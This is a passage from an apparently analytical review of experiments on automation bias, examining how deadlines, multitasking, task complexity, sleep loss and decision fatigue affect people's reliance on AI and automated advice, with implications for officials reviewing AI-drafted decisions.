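This score equals the ordinary weight of advice when the final answer lies between the first estimate and the AI's. But it is never negative, so it counts any change of mind as reliance. If an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50% and the expert then says 20%, the ordinary weight is −0.5 and this score is 0.25. Few people would give the same estimate for the same image two weeks later, even without an AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI advice. If the countdown made estimates noisier,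 the score would rise even if the AI's influence did not.

The countdown seems to have made the experts' estimates worse. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without it and 15.3 with it (p = .045, one-tailed). This is the second reason for care, because people with noisier judgment should give good advice more weight. If 0.49 was the right weight without the countdown, and the experts' errors were independent of the AI's, the formula for combining two estimates gives a right weight of 0.55 with the countdown. This matches the observed figure exactly, which is partly luck because both error figures are uncertain, but a rise of 0.06 is about what a sensible expert would show.

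With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so the AI roughly made up for the lost time. Rosbach and colleagues then looked for harm in individual cases, using the 25% level that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. They counted how often an expert first placed an image on the correct side of 25%, saw an AI estimate on the wrong side, and switched to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition.

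The identical counts do not rule out a moderate effect. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 4 percentage points higher with the countdown than the 7% without it. The 7% is also not an overreliance rate, because the 280 estimates include those where the AI was right. Some of the reversals may have been chance, since an estimate near 25% can move to the other side of that threshold when someone reconsiders it.

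The AI reduced the average error, but it made 38 right classifications wrong and corrected only 29 wrong ones. An adviser can therefore make people's estimates more accurate and still worsen the yes-or-no decisions that depend on them.

When wrong advice overturned a correct answer, the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias under pressure. But each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, and the 8.4-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The researchers reported the gap without testing it statistically.

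### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Answering first helps people notice the AI's errors only when their own answer differs from the AI's. In the referee's case above, two of the ten wrong drafts got through because she had made the same mistake herself. Such agreement can also make people surer of a wrong answer, which psychologists call *false confirmation*. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined this effect among the same 28 experts.

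The researchers first selected cases where the expert's final estimate was more than 5 points off and the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. In these cases, the further the expert's first estimate was from the AI's, the further the final one was too. In a wider set of cases where the expert had started out wrong, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer more than the expert's own first estimate did when the two were close (0.60 against 0.25), and about the same when they were far apart (0.43 against 0.47). Experts were also more confident when the AI roughly agreed with them, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with 3.2.

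Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen the link between how far an expert's first estimate was from the AI's and how far the final answer was from it, but the link was weaker. For every 20 points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final answer stayed about 13 points from the AI's without the countdown and about 11 with it. They conclude that time pressure did not increase confirmation bias, and suggest that a general tendency to follow the AI may have overshadowed that bias.

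The two findings probably reflect the same effect. Someone who keeps 13 of 20 points of distance from the AI's figure has moved 35% of the way to it, and someone who keeps 11 has moved about 45%. A higher weight on the advice would therefore produce the weaker link, which isn't separate evidence that hurried experts became more open to advice they disagreed with. The researchers also kept only cases in which the final answer was wrong, so this part of the analysis leaves out experts whom the AI had led to the right answer.

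The companion paper's main lesson for an office concerns shared mistakes more than time pressure. If a drafting tool tends to make the same mistakes as its users, a reviewer who decides a case before reading the draft will feel reassured when it repeats her error, however much time she has.

### Thirty seconds, or money to lose

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared deadlines with penalties for mistakes as ways to put pressure on people making decisions with AI help. They asked 302 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review without help, then saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer. In one set of reviews, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. In the timed set, they earned the 50 cents only if they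 answered correctly within 30 seconds.

People are bad at telling genuine reviews from fake ones, with an accuracy of about 55% in earlier work, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's verdict was wrong half the time, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. A third of the participants saw only the verdict, a third also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted in the text, and a third read a short explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the review was genuine or why it was fake, depending on the AI's verdict, and it could give reasons for either.

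Haduong and Smith used two measures instead of a single overreliance rate: how often people who were wrong at first switched when the AI was right, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The time limit significantly lowered both among people given ChatGPT's explanations. Both also fell among those given highlighted words.

The researchers say that stress led people to rely on the AI more. Some participants reported this, and one said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But hurried people switched to the AI's right answers less often. If they had merely followed it more, they would have switched to its right answers more often as well as to its wrong ones. The time limit seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, which is a different problem from deferring too much.

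The measures are also noisy. Each person judged eight reviews per condition, and the AI was right on four of them. Since people's first answers were about as accurate as guesses, each measure is based on about two reviews per person.

The time limit may have affected people more by making them nervous than by taking time away. Without a limit, they spent an average of 30 seconds on the reviews, so a 30-second limit should have made little difference to a typical person. With the limit, they spent only 20 seconds. Unlike the people who estimated river lengths, they hurried more than they needed to, perhaps because money was at stake on each answer.

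The threat of losing 80 cents, by contrast, slowed people down. They took 40% longer over the first decision and 10% longer over the advice. This fits the account based on the effort of checking, but their accuracy hardly changed. People without explanations, and those with ChatGPT's, were slightly worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. More time and care may do little good when the reviews contain few clues that a person can use. An official with a file is usually better off, since the file often contains the evidence that would expose a bad draft.

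In Haduong and Smith's study, ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy overall and improved both measures when there was no added pressure. The time limit cancelled that improvement. Tatasciore and Loft had found that a shorter limit hurt people even when an aid explained its reasoning. Given Haduong and Smith's result, hurried people may also lose the benefit of the explanation.

### Ten or thirty minutes with a chatbot

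In these experiments people chose among fixed answers or gave a number. Officials also write, and a large language model (LLM) can summarise the file for them or supply arguments. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied this kind of help with 393 participants. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for an end to the lawsuits against it. Participants had seven documents of uneven quality, including a government brochure, a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay giving reasons for their decision.

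Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In pilot tests, people without a limit had taken about 20. OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o, which had been given all the documents, was available to some participants for the first third of the time, to some for the last third, to some throughout and to others not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

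| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of the chatbot depended on how much time people had (p < .001 for the interaction). With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored highest, significantly above those who got it at the end but not significantly above those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the ranking reversed, but none of the differences in essay scores between the groups was significant. The firmest finding is that the extra 20 minutes helped people who began alone much more than those who had the chatbot from the start. Those who never had the chatbot gained 3.0 points, while those who had it throughout gained 1.2.

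The essays suggest why. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that were not in the chatbot's answers. People who never had the chatbot made 2.1 more such arguments with 30 minutes than with 10, while people who had it throughout made 0.07 more. People who had it at the start made only 0.28 more, although they then had 20 minutes to work alone. They seem to have settled early on the points it gave them. The timers in the alien experiment had a similar after-effect, as people kept working the way they had started.

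The experiment doesn't show whether hurried people accept more wrong advice, because participants probably had few errors to catch. In testing, Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. But participants could still miss things it left out. After the 30-minute task, people who had used the chatbot throughout recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those who never had it. They also judged the trustworthiness of fewer sources correctly (34% against 44%). A caseworker who learns a file mainly through a model's answers may therefore struggle to notice what those answers leave out.

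These losses did not grow under the shorter limit. With 10 minutes, people remembered about two documents whether or not they had the chatbot. Time pressure did not increase overlap with the chatbot's wording either. Among people with constant access, 64% of the 10-minute essays shared wording with the chatbot's answers, compared with 85% of the 30-minute essays. In essays with overlap, it covered about half of the words at both time limits. Outright copying was rare. Overlap is a crude measure of reliance, because people with more time also had more answers to borrow from, and similar wording need not mean borrowing. But these results give no sign that a deadline made people rely more on the chatbot's text.

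Late access had one clear benefit, though only for people with plenty of time. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot in the last third wrote more balanced essays than those who never had it, with a similar number of arguments. Several had started with arguments for only one side and used the chatbot to find some for the other. With 10 minutes, 38% of those with late access could not use it effectively. A rule that officials must form their own view before opening the AI's draft could likewise fail if they have no time left to learn from the draft.

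In earlier experiments on mathematics teaching and creative writing, which Zhi and colleagues review, late access also gave better results, but participants had enough time for the task. Zhi and colleagues found no experiments that varied access to a language model when time was short, so studies of language models under time limits appear to be few. None of the experiments described here asked people to review a finished decision letter with planted errors under a time limit, which would be the closest laboratory equivalent of the Nevada referee's job.

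### Results by task

In the table, "more" means that people followed the AI more under the tighter limit, whether or not that was a mistake.

| Study and sample | Task and order of advice | Time pressure | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 online participants | Logic puzzles, advice first | Timers in alternate shifts | Slightly more, not significant (51% to 56% of faulty advice accepted) |
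| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 online participants | Logic puzzles, advice first | Timers throughout or never | More (41% to 59%) |
| The same 316 participants | Logic puzzles, advice second | Timers throughout or never | Slightly more (36% to 44%) |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts | Tumour cell estimates, own estimate two weeks earlier | 10-second countdown | Higher weight on advice (0.49 to 0.55), but no more correct answers overturned (19 of 280 in both conditions) |
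| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and counting, advice second | Less time for the final decision | Less |
| Rastogi and colleagues, as summarised by others | Predictions with an AI's output | Less time for the task | More anchoring on the AI |
| Haduong and Smith, 302 online participants | Spotting fake hotel reviews, advice second | 30-second limit | Mixed: with ChatGPT's explanations, fewer switches to right advice and less resistance to wrong advice |
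| Zhi and colleagues, 393 online participants | Essay from seven documents, chatbot early, late, throughout or never | 10 minutes instead of 30 | Acceptance of wrong advice not measured; early access helped most when time was short |

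## Multitasking, interruptions and complex cases

Most people in the deadline experiments had one thing to do. A referee who reviews drafts may also be answering the telephone, watching new appeals come in and preparing for the afternoon's hearing. On the attention account, this multitasking should do more harm than a short deadline. Experiments with simulated cockpits support that prediction, but an experiment with simulated prescribing software does not, possibly because checking a medication alert is much harder than checking a gauge.

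### Three tasks on one screen

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. An automatic system monitored the aircraft's gauges and dealt with most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. In one experiment they also had to steer and manage the fuel by hand, while in another their only task was to monitor the automatic system.

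*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report, describes what seems to be the experiment with several tasks. The 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level. Next to these tasks, pointers fluctuated on four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

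With a ten-second window, a second task could cause omission errors by making people check the gauges less often. Suppose one glance is enough to spot a fault. A person who looks every ten seconds will catch every fault that the computer misses. A person who is busy steering and looks only every 30 seconds will catch about a third of them, and she could miss the rest without having formed any opinion about how far to trust the computer.

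For some participants, the system caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next 11, people with the alternating system caught significantly more of the faults that the system had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant reliability stayed low. In the experiment where monitoring was the only task, people detected the faults very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

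The extra tasks alone can't explain the misses. During ten minutes of practice, participants did all three tasks by hand, and both groups detected most of the faults. People did well with three tasks and no aid, and with an aid and no other tasks, but badly with the other tasks and an aid of constant reliability. These results come close to the four-group comparison needed to test amplification, although the practice was short and the single-task results come from a separate experiment.

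Parasuraman and colleagues explained the effect of constant reliability with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people settle their view of a device when they first encounter it and then stop questioning it. On this account, people keep questioning a system whose performance varies. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the others, so some of the habit seems to have persisted.

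People whose system missed 7 of the 16 faults were no more watchful than people whose system missed 2. If people weighed the effort of checking against the chance of an error, those with the worse system should have looked at the gauges more often. But the experimenters had divided 24 people among four groups, so only a very large difference in watchfulness would have shown up.

The instructions may also have contributed. The experimenters told participants that monitoring would be automated and that they should concentrate on steering and fuel, while still watching for faults the automation missed. Participants who mostly ignored the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. Ignoring the gauges does not seem to have helped them with the other tasks, since people who caught fewer faults were no better at steering or managing fuel.

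In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants steered better when a computer took over the gauges or the fuel, although this benefit faded with practice. The experimenters had planted small irregularities in whichever task the computer was doing. Participants later reported 50% of them when the computer steered, 40% when it monitored the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. These figures are rough, because the experimenters avoided encouraging people to search for irregularities.

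A missed fault in the cockpit task disappears after ten seconds, but a wrong draft stays on an official's screen until she signs it, which should protect her. If the telephone rings while she is reading, she can go back to the same paragraph. A second task harms her checking only if she doesn't go back or has forgotten what she read.

### Flying with and without a monitor

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether people would miss the same events without an aid. They compared performance on a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part, half of them with the computer's help. Those who had only the instruments outperformed those with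 the computer, and Aviation Today reports that the aided group's response rates did not come close to theirs.

*Automation*, which appears to report the same experiment, explains that both groups faced exactly the same events. If people missed events because flying is demanding or because they are careless, the group without the computer should have missed them too. So at least the omission errors came from having an aid. Commission errors are harder to compare this way, since a person without an aid has no wrong recommendation to follow. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly, so whether it is worth having depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are.

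This experiment is good evidence that an aid can cause errors in a busy setting, but it does not show that a busier setting leads to more of them, because no group flew with fewer demands.

### Medical students and wrong alerts

David Lyell and colleagues varied both the automated aid and the workload in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Their participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia. Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients, using software modelled on hospital systems. For each patient, one medicine on the list was so dangerous that it should never be prescribed in that case, and the rest were safe.

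In a third of the cases, the software raised an alert only about the dangerous medicine. In another third it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In the remaining cases it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. A student who prescribed the dangerous medicine made an omission error, and one who withheld the safe medicine made a commission error. The researchers had told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which was a click away.

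Simple cases had three medicines and three further facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while complex cases had eight medicines and nine further facts. A third set had simple cases with an interruption. While the student was reading the drug reference, a new task appeared, and she had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before she could go on.

| Case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Increase in points | Withheld the safe medicine, no alerts | Withheld it, wrong alerts | Increase in points |
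|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 24.5 | 6.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 |

Automation bias was large in every kind of case and did not grow with workload. Even students who had only three medicines to prescribe and were not interrupted usually followed the false alert. Correct alerts, however, cut the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine from about half to 8%.

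Lyell and colleagues tested the effect of load by comparing error rates in interrupted and complex cases with those in simple ones. When alerts were wrong, the omission error rate in interrupted cases differed from that in simple cases by 0.1 percentage points (p = 1.0), and the commission error rate was 9.7 points lower (p = .08). In complex cases, the omission error rate was 4.2 points lower (p = .46) and the commission error rate was 5.0 points lower (p = .35). The only significant difference was in cases without alerts, where students withheld the safe medicine more often in complex cases than in simple ones (12.5% against 3.3%, p = .007).

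A test for amplification has to compare the increases in the table instead. All four are smaller under load than in simple cases, by 7 to 14 points. If every answer is treated as independent, the margin of error on each of these differences is roughly 14 to 17 points. The data are therefore consistent with load having increased the effect by at most about 10 points for omission errors and at most a negligible amount for commission errors.

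Load could still be harmful despite these results. The complex cases may not have been much harder, since without alerts students missed the dangerous medicine about as often as in simple cases. When the alerts were wrong, nearly four in five students missed it even in simple cases, which left little room for load to make things worse. The interruptions were also mild, because students returned to find their half-finished orders still on the screen and had plenty of time to work out where they had been. Lyell and colleagues suspect that more demanding competing work, as on a real ward, could have given another result.

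The comparison for interruptions is also flawed because it excluded students who did not trigger the interruption, which appeared only while a student was viewing drug information. This removed 36 students from the cases without alerts but only 4 from the cases with wrong alerts, so the group without alerts probably contains a larger share of conscientious checkers.

Lyell and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues with general practitioners, in which a panel had rated the difficulty of each case. Without an aid, the practitioners made worse decisions on difficult cases than on medium ones, but difficulty did not affect commission errors. The null result for complexity therefore cannot be explained only by cases that differed too little in difficulty.

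### Who made the errors

In a 2018 analysis of the same experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who made omission errors had experienced significantly lower cognitive load than those who made none, as reported in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a third analysis of the data. Students did find the complex cases more demanding than the simple ones, so the measure was detecting some differences in load.

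A natural explanation is that checking takes effort. A student who looks up each medicine and compares it with the patient's allergies and test results will find the case demanding and will catch the dangerous medicine, while a student who waits for an alert will find the case easy. Low load would then be a result of not checking, so the finding provides little evidence about what happens when someone else adds to the load. The finding fits Hockey's account, in which a person can avoid strain by aiming lower. It also means that an office can't identify its over-reliant reviewers by asking who feels overworked.

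The 2019 analysis used the software's log of which drug references students opened and for how long. Students who didn't open the reference for the medicine behind a false alert were more likely to follow the alert. When the alerts were wrong, fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine than when there were no alerts at all, so the lack of an alert for that medicine seems to have reassured them. The median simple case took under three minutes and opening a reference took little effort, but 11 of the 120 students never opened one.

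Students often made the wrong decision even after opening the right page, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". Without alerts, 35% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that would have shown the danger, and with wrong alerts 46% did. Among students who opened the page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe medicine.

Load did change how students checked. When they opened references, they spent 33.6% of their time reading them in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. The median complex case took about twice as long as the median simple one (5 minutes 25 seconds against 2 minutes 45 seconds). Multiplying these figures gives roughly a minute of reading in both, or about 18 seconds per medicine in a simple case and 8 in a complex one. Students seem to have set aside a fixed amount of time for checking, which left less for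 each medicine in complex cases.

Alerts also reduced the share of time spent reading, from 34% with no alerts to 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The researchers looked for interactions between factors but kept none between alerts and complexity in their model, so they found no sign that alerts reduced checking more in complex cases. Complexity also did not change how many students opened the reference for the medicine that mattered. So less thorough checking in complex cases did not lead to more errors here, perhaps because students could catch the dangerous medicines with a brief look, if they looked at all.

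### How hard the suggestion is to check

Cockpit and prescribing experiments differ on whether people need a second task before they rely too heavily on automation. In the cockpit experiments they did, and for years specialists in aviation and process control took this as the general rule. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care, and found exceptions. People with a single task also showed automation bias, typically when they were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when it was hard to tell whether the automation was right.

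They called this property of a task its *verification complexity*, meaning the mental work needed to establish whether a suggestion is correct. It depends on how much information a person has to find, keep in mind and combine. A gauge has low verification complexity because one look shows whether the pointer is where it should be. The complexity of a medication alert is higher because the student has to read about the medicine and then check it against the patient's other medicines, conditions and test results.

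Two drafts on a referee's desk could differ in the same way. One refuses an appeal because it arrived after the deadline, which the referee can check from the date stamp on the appeal form. The other refuses benefits because the worker left her job without good cause. Whether she had good cause depends on a changed shift roster, two messages to her manager, a doctor's letter, the employer's reply and a remark late in the hearing transcript. The draft may describe everything else accurately and still reach the wrong result because it leaves out the doctor's letter.

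Suppose the referee notices any relevant item in a file 90% of the time. She will then complete the check of the late appeal, which needs one item, 90% of the time. If the other draft needs all six items, and her chance of noticing one doesn't depend on the rest, she will complete that check only 53% of the time (0.9^6). If a second task lowers her chance of noticing each item to 80%, her success rate falls from 90% to 80% on the late appeal and from 53% to 26% on the other draft.

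In this example, the difficulty of the check and the second task both matter, and the second task matters more when the check is long. This is closer to Lyell and Coiera's conclusion than the claim that difficulty matters and busyness doesn't. They associate automation bias with the cognitive load people experience in making the decision, and they found that it also occurs without multitasking. Lyell and colleagues also report that the complexity of simultaneous tasks appears to add up. An earlier review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011), listed workload, complexity and lack of time together as conditions that strain a person's mental resources. The two reviews disagree less about whether load matters than about whether it has to come from a second task.

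An experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues contrast with their own, fits the proposal well. People monitored an automatic system less well when its display was harder to read. The easier display had gauges with the critical region marked, while the harder one showed raw numbers and required people to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading.

Bias did not increase in the prescribing experiment's complex cases, but the experiment was not a good test of the proposal. The complex cases mostly gave students more medicines and patient details to get through, with still only one false alert to judge. Whether the list had three medicines or eight, a student could test that alert by opening one drug reference and checking it against the patient's notes. The complexity mainly added work, as a longer queue does, and only partly resembled that of the draft about good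 cause. To test verification complexity, the researchers would have had to vary how many places a student must look to judge a single alert.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Lyell and Coiera rated the tasks in studies that other people had designed for other purposes, and monitoring and diagnosis differ in many ways besides the difficulty of checking. Few of the studies tested whether people with the aid made significantly more errors than people without it, and the field has no agreed measure of complexity. In more recent work on AI advice, Swaroop and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Zhi and colleagues all gave their participants one task at a time, so their results can't show how people treat a drafted decision when they are interrupted.

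If the proposal is right, an office should consider which cases its officials review as well as how many. A count of files per day treats the late appeal and the dispute about good cause as equal work, though a referee can verify the first in a minute and might need an hour for the second. Telling people to check more carefully may not help much. Lyell and colleagues report that prompts to verify, like training, have had little success so far. One reason may be that people can look at the right information and still make the error, as the students who opened the right page did.

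Software can make some checks easier, for example by linking each finding in a draft to the page of the transcript that supports it. In the late appeal, the referee could then check the finding at a glance. In the dispute about good cause, the links would help her check the five items that the draft mentions, but she would still have to search the whole file to discover that there was a doctor's letter. If the links make the draft look well supported, she may be less inclined to search.

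## Fatigue and long runs of cases

An official who misses a doctor's letter at four in the afternoon may have slept badly, may have been reading files since eight, or may have stopped looking because the tool's last 40 drafts were sound. Even someone who is wide awake can come to believe, after a run of sound drafts, that checking is a waste of time. A nap or a lunch break would not change that belief, though her colleagues might blame tiredness in all three cases.

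### A night without sleep

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011) tested how sleep loss changes people's use of automated advice. Their 32 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the participant had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and for half the participants it also carried out the remaining steps once they had confirmed it. Participants could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, valves and graphs to see each reading for ten seconds.

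Each participant worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another, a week apart, from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available in the middle three. The aid was correct on all 18 faults in the first session and on the first 18 in the second, then wrong on the next one, just before the final block, when participants worked without it. The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

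| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings that people opened | 92% | 97% |
| People who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Sleepy people checked more and made fewer commission errors. Slowness could explain why they took longer, since their reactions in a simple test were also slower at night, but not why they opened more of the readings. Reichenbach and colleagues had thought that sleepy people might save effort by checking less. They now suggest that people who know they are tired take fewer risks, or that checking helped them stay awake.

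The extra care had drawbacks. Participants rated the night session as more effortful, and during faults at night they took longer and longer to click on a communications icon that appeared about twice a minute. Hockey's account of compensation would predict that they neglect a side task like this. Participants whose aid also did the repairs identified faults as quickly at night as by day while they had it, but when they lost it in the last block, they had much more trouble at night than by day.

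The difference between seven people and one is based on a single wrong diagnosis per person. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about .04, which would have been about .11 if one more person had followed the aid at night. The order of the sessions adds further uncertainty. The people who saw the wrong diagnosis by day had first used the aid at night, a week earlier, when participants generally checked it most thoroughly, and they may have come to trust it more as a result.

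The task also left time for extra effort. A fault came up only every six or seven minutes, and a check took a few clicks. Reichenbach and colleagues think their result may hold only when the workload is fairly low. An official with a queue of drafts has no quiet minutes between them to recover, and would have to finish fewer cases to check more.

Sleep loss may do more harm when circumstances change. Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* reports that researchers who simulated high-stakes decisions in a laboratory concluded that it may hinder people's ability to adapt to the unexpected. The Berlin students did not need to adapt, because someone who opens every reading for every fault will find the one that contradicts the aid even if they suspected nothing beforehand. A referee with a fixed list of things to check can do the same with a draft,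 but the list won't help her notice that a case is unlike any on which it was based.

### Parole rulings between meals

The best-known evidence on hours of work is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a late-morning snack and a lunch break. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

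Danziger and colleagues thought that judges who had made many decisions were taking the easier option by leaving the prisoner's situation as it was. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written reasons were about half as long. The decline in favourable rulings remained when the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the crime, earlier imprisonments, months served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. Researchers call such a decline *decision fatigue*, which Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) define in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* as "a gradual shift toward decisions that are less cognitively effortful".

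This reading requires that the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined the data, obtained another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff. They concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to win. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they took account of whether prisoners had a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was as steep.

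Glöckner also found the effect implausibly large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference (d) of 1.96, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call large. Ego depletion, the wearing down of self-control, made no difference to anchoring in an earlier experiment, and laboratory studies put its effect at 0.25 at most.

He then simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, takes the cases in random order and never tires. This judge has a rough time limit for each session and postpones any case that looks too long to finish before the break. With 15 minutes left, nearly any case fits. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones still fit, by Glöckner's figures. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would be favourable (0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46)). The postponed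 cases open the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings there. The simulation produced a decline similar in size and shape to the one in the parole data.

Glöckner's simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges did not see the details beforehand. Without that foresight, the decline appeared in the simulation only when he also copied two features of the original study: the removal of the last 5% of cases in each session and a slight correlation between successive rulings. He showed only that most of the pattern could have arisen without fatigue.

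The same artefact could mislead an office that checks its logs for overreliance. Referees take longer to rewrite a bad draft than to sign a good one. If they leave the awkward files until after lunch, the share of accepted drafts in the log will rise through the morning, even if every referee checks the last draft as carefully as the first.

Writers on artificial intelligence in law nevertheless cite the "hungry judge" to answer worries about biased decision aids and to argue for using them, a practice Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects to in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*. Even if the effect were real, it would not support that argument very well. It would show that judges decide differently late in a session, but not whether a hungry, tired judge would notice a mistake in the aid's recommendation.

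### Larger records and smaller effects

Other researchers have looked for decision fatigue in records of loans and medical care. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) analysed 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank on requests to change the terms of a loan. The officers handled an average of 46 requests a day and rejected about 60% of them. A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and about a 32% chance between noon and 2 p.m. The chance recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m.

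This effect is about four percentage points, compared with 60 in the parole rulings. Even so, Baer and Schnall estimated that it cost the bank $509,023 in a month, because customers repaid less often when officers rejected their requests (39%) than when officers approved them (53%). Some of that gap probably arose because officers approved the customers who looked more likely to repay, and the researchers could adjust only for the risk factors in the bank's database. They also had no record of when each officer started work or took a break, so they used the hour of the day as a proxy for fatigue.

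Most of the studies come from health care. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises earlier research showing that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. At an orthopaedic clinic, Persson and colleagues found that surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of patients at the start of a half-day shift and 20% at the end. Few of these researchers had fixed their analyses in advance, and a change in either direction can be made to fit the theory afterwards. For example, if surgeons had scheduled more operations later in the shift, researchers could have explained the rise by treating surgery as the easier option.

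Persson then took part in a much stricter test. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, in which 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed to be seen on a five-level scale. A journal had accepted the design before the researchers had access to the data. The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher ratings, which are the safe choice when a serious illness seems unlikely but would take more questions to rule out. They also expected tired nurses to choose the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint more often.

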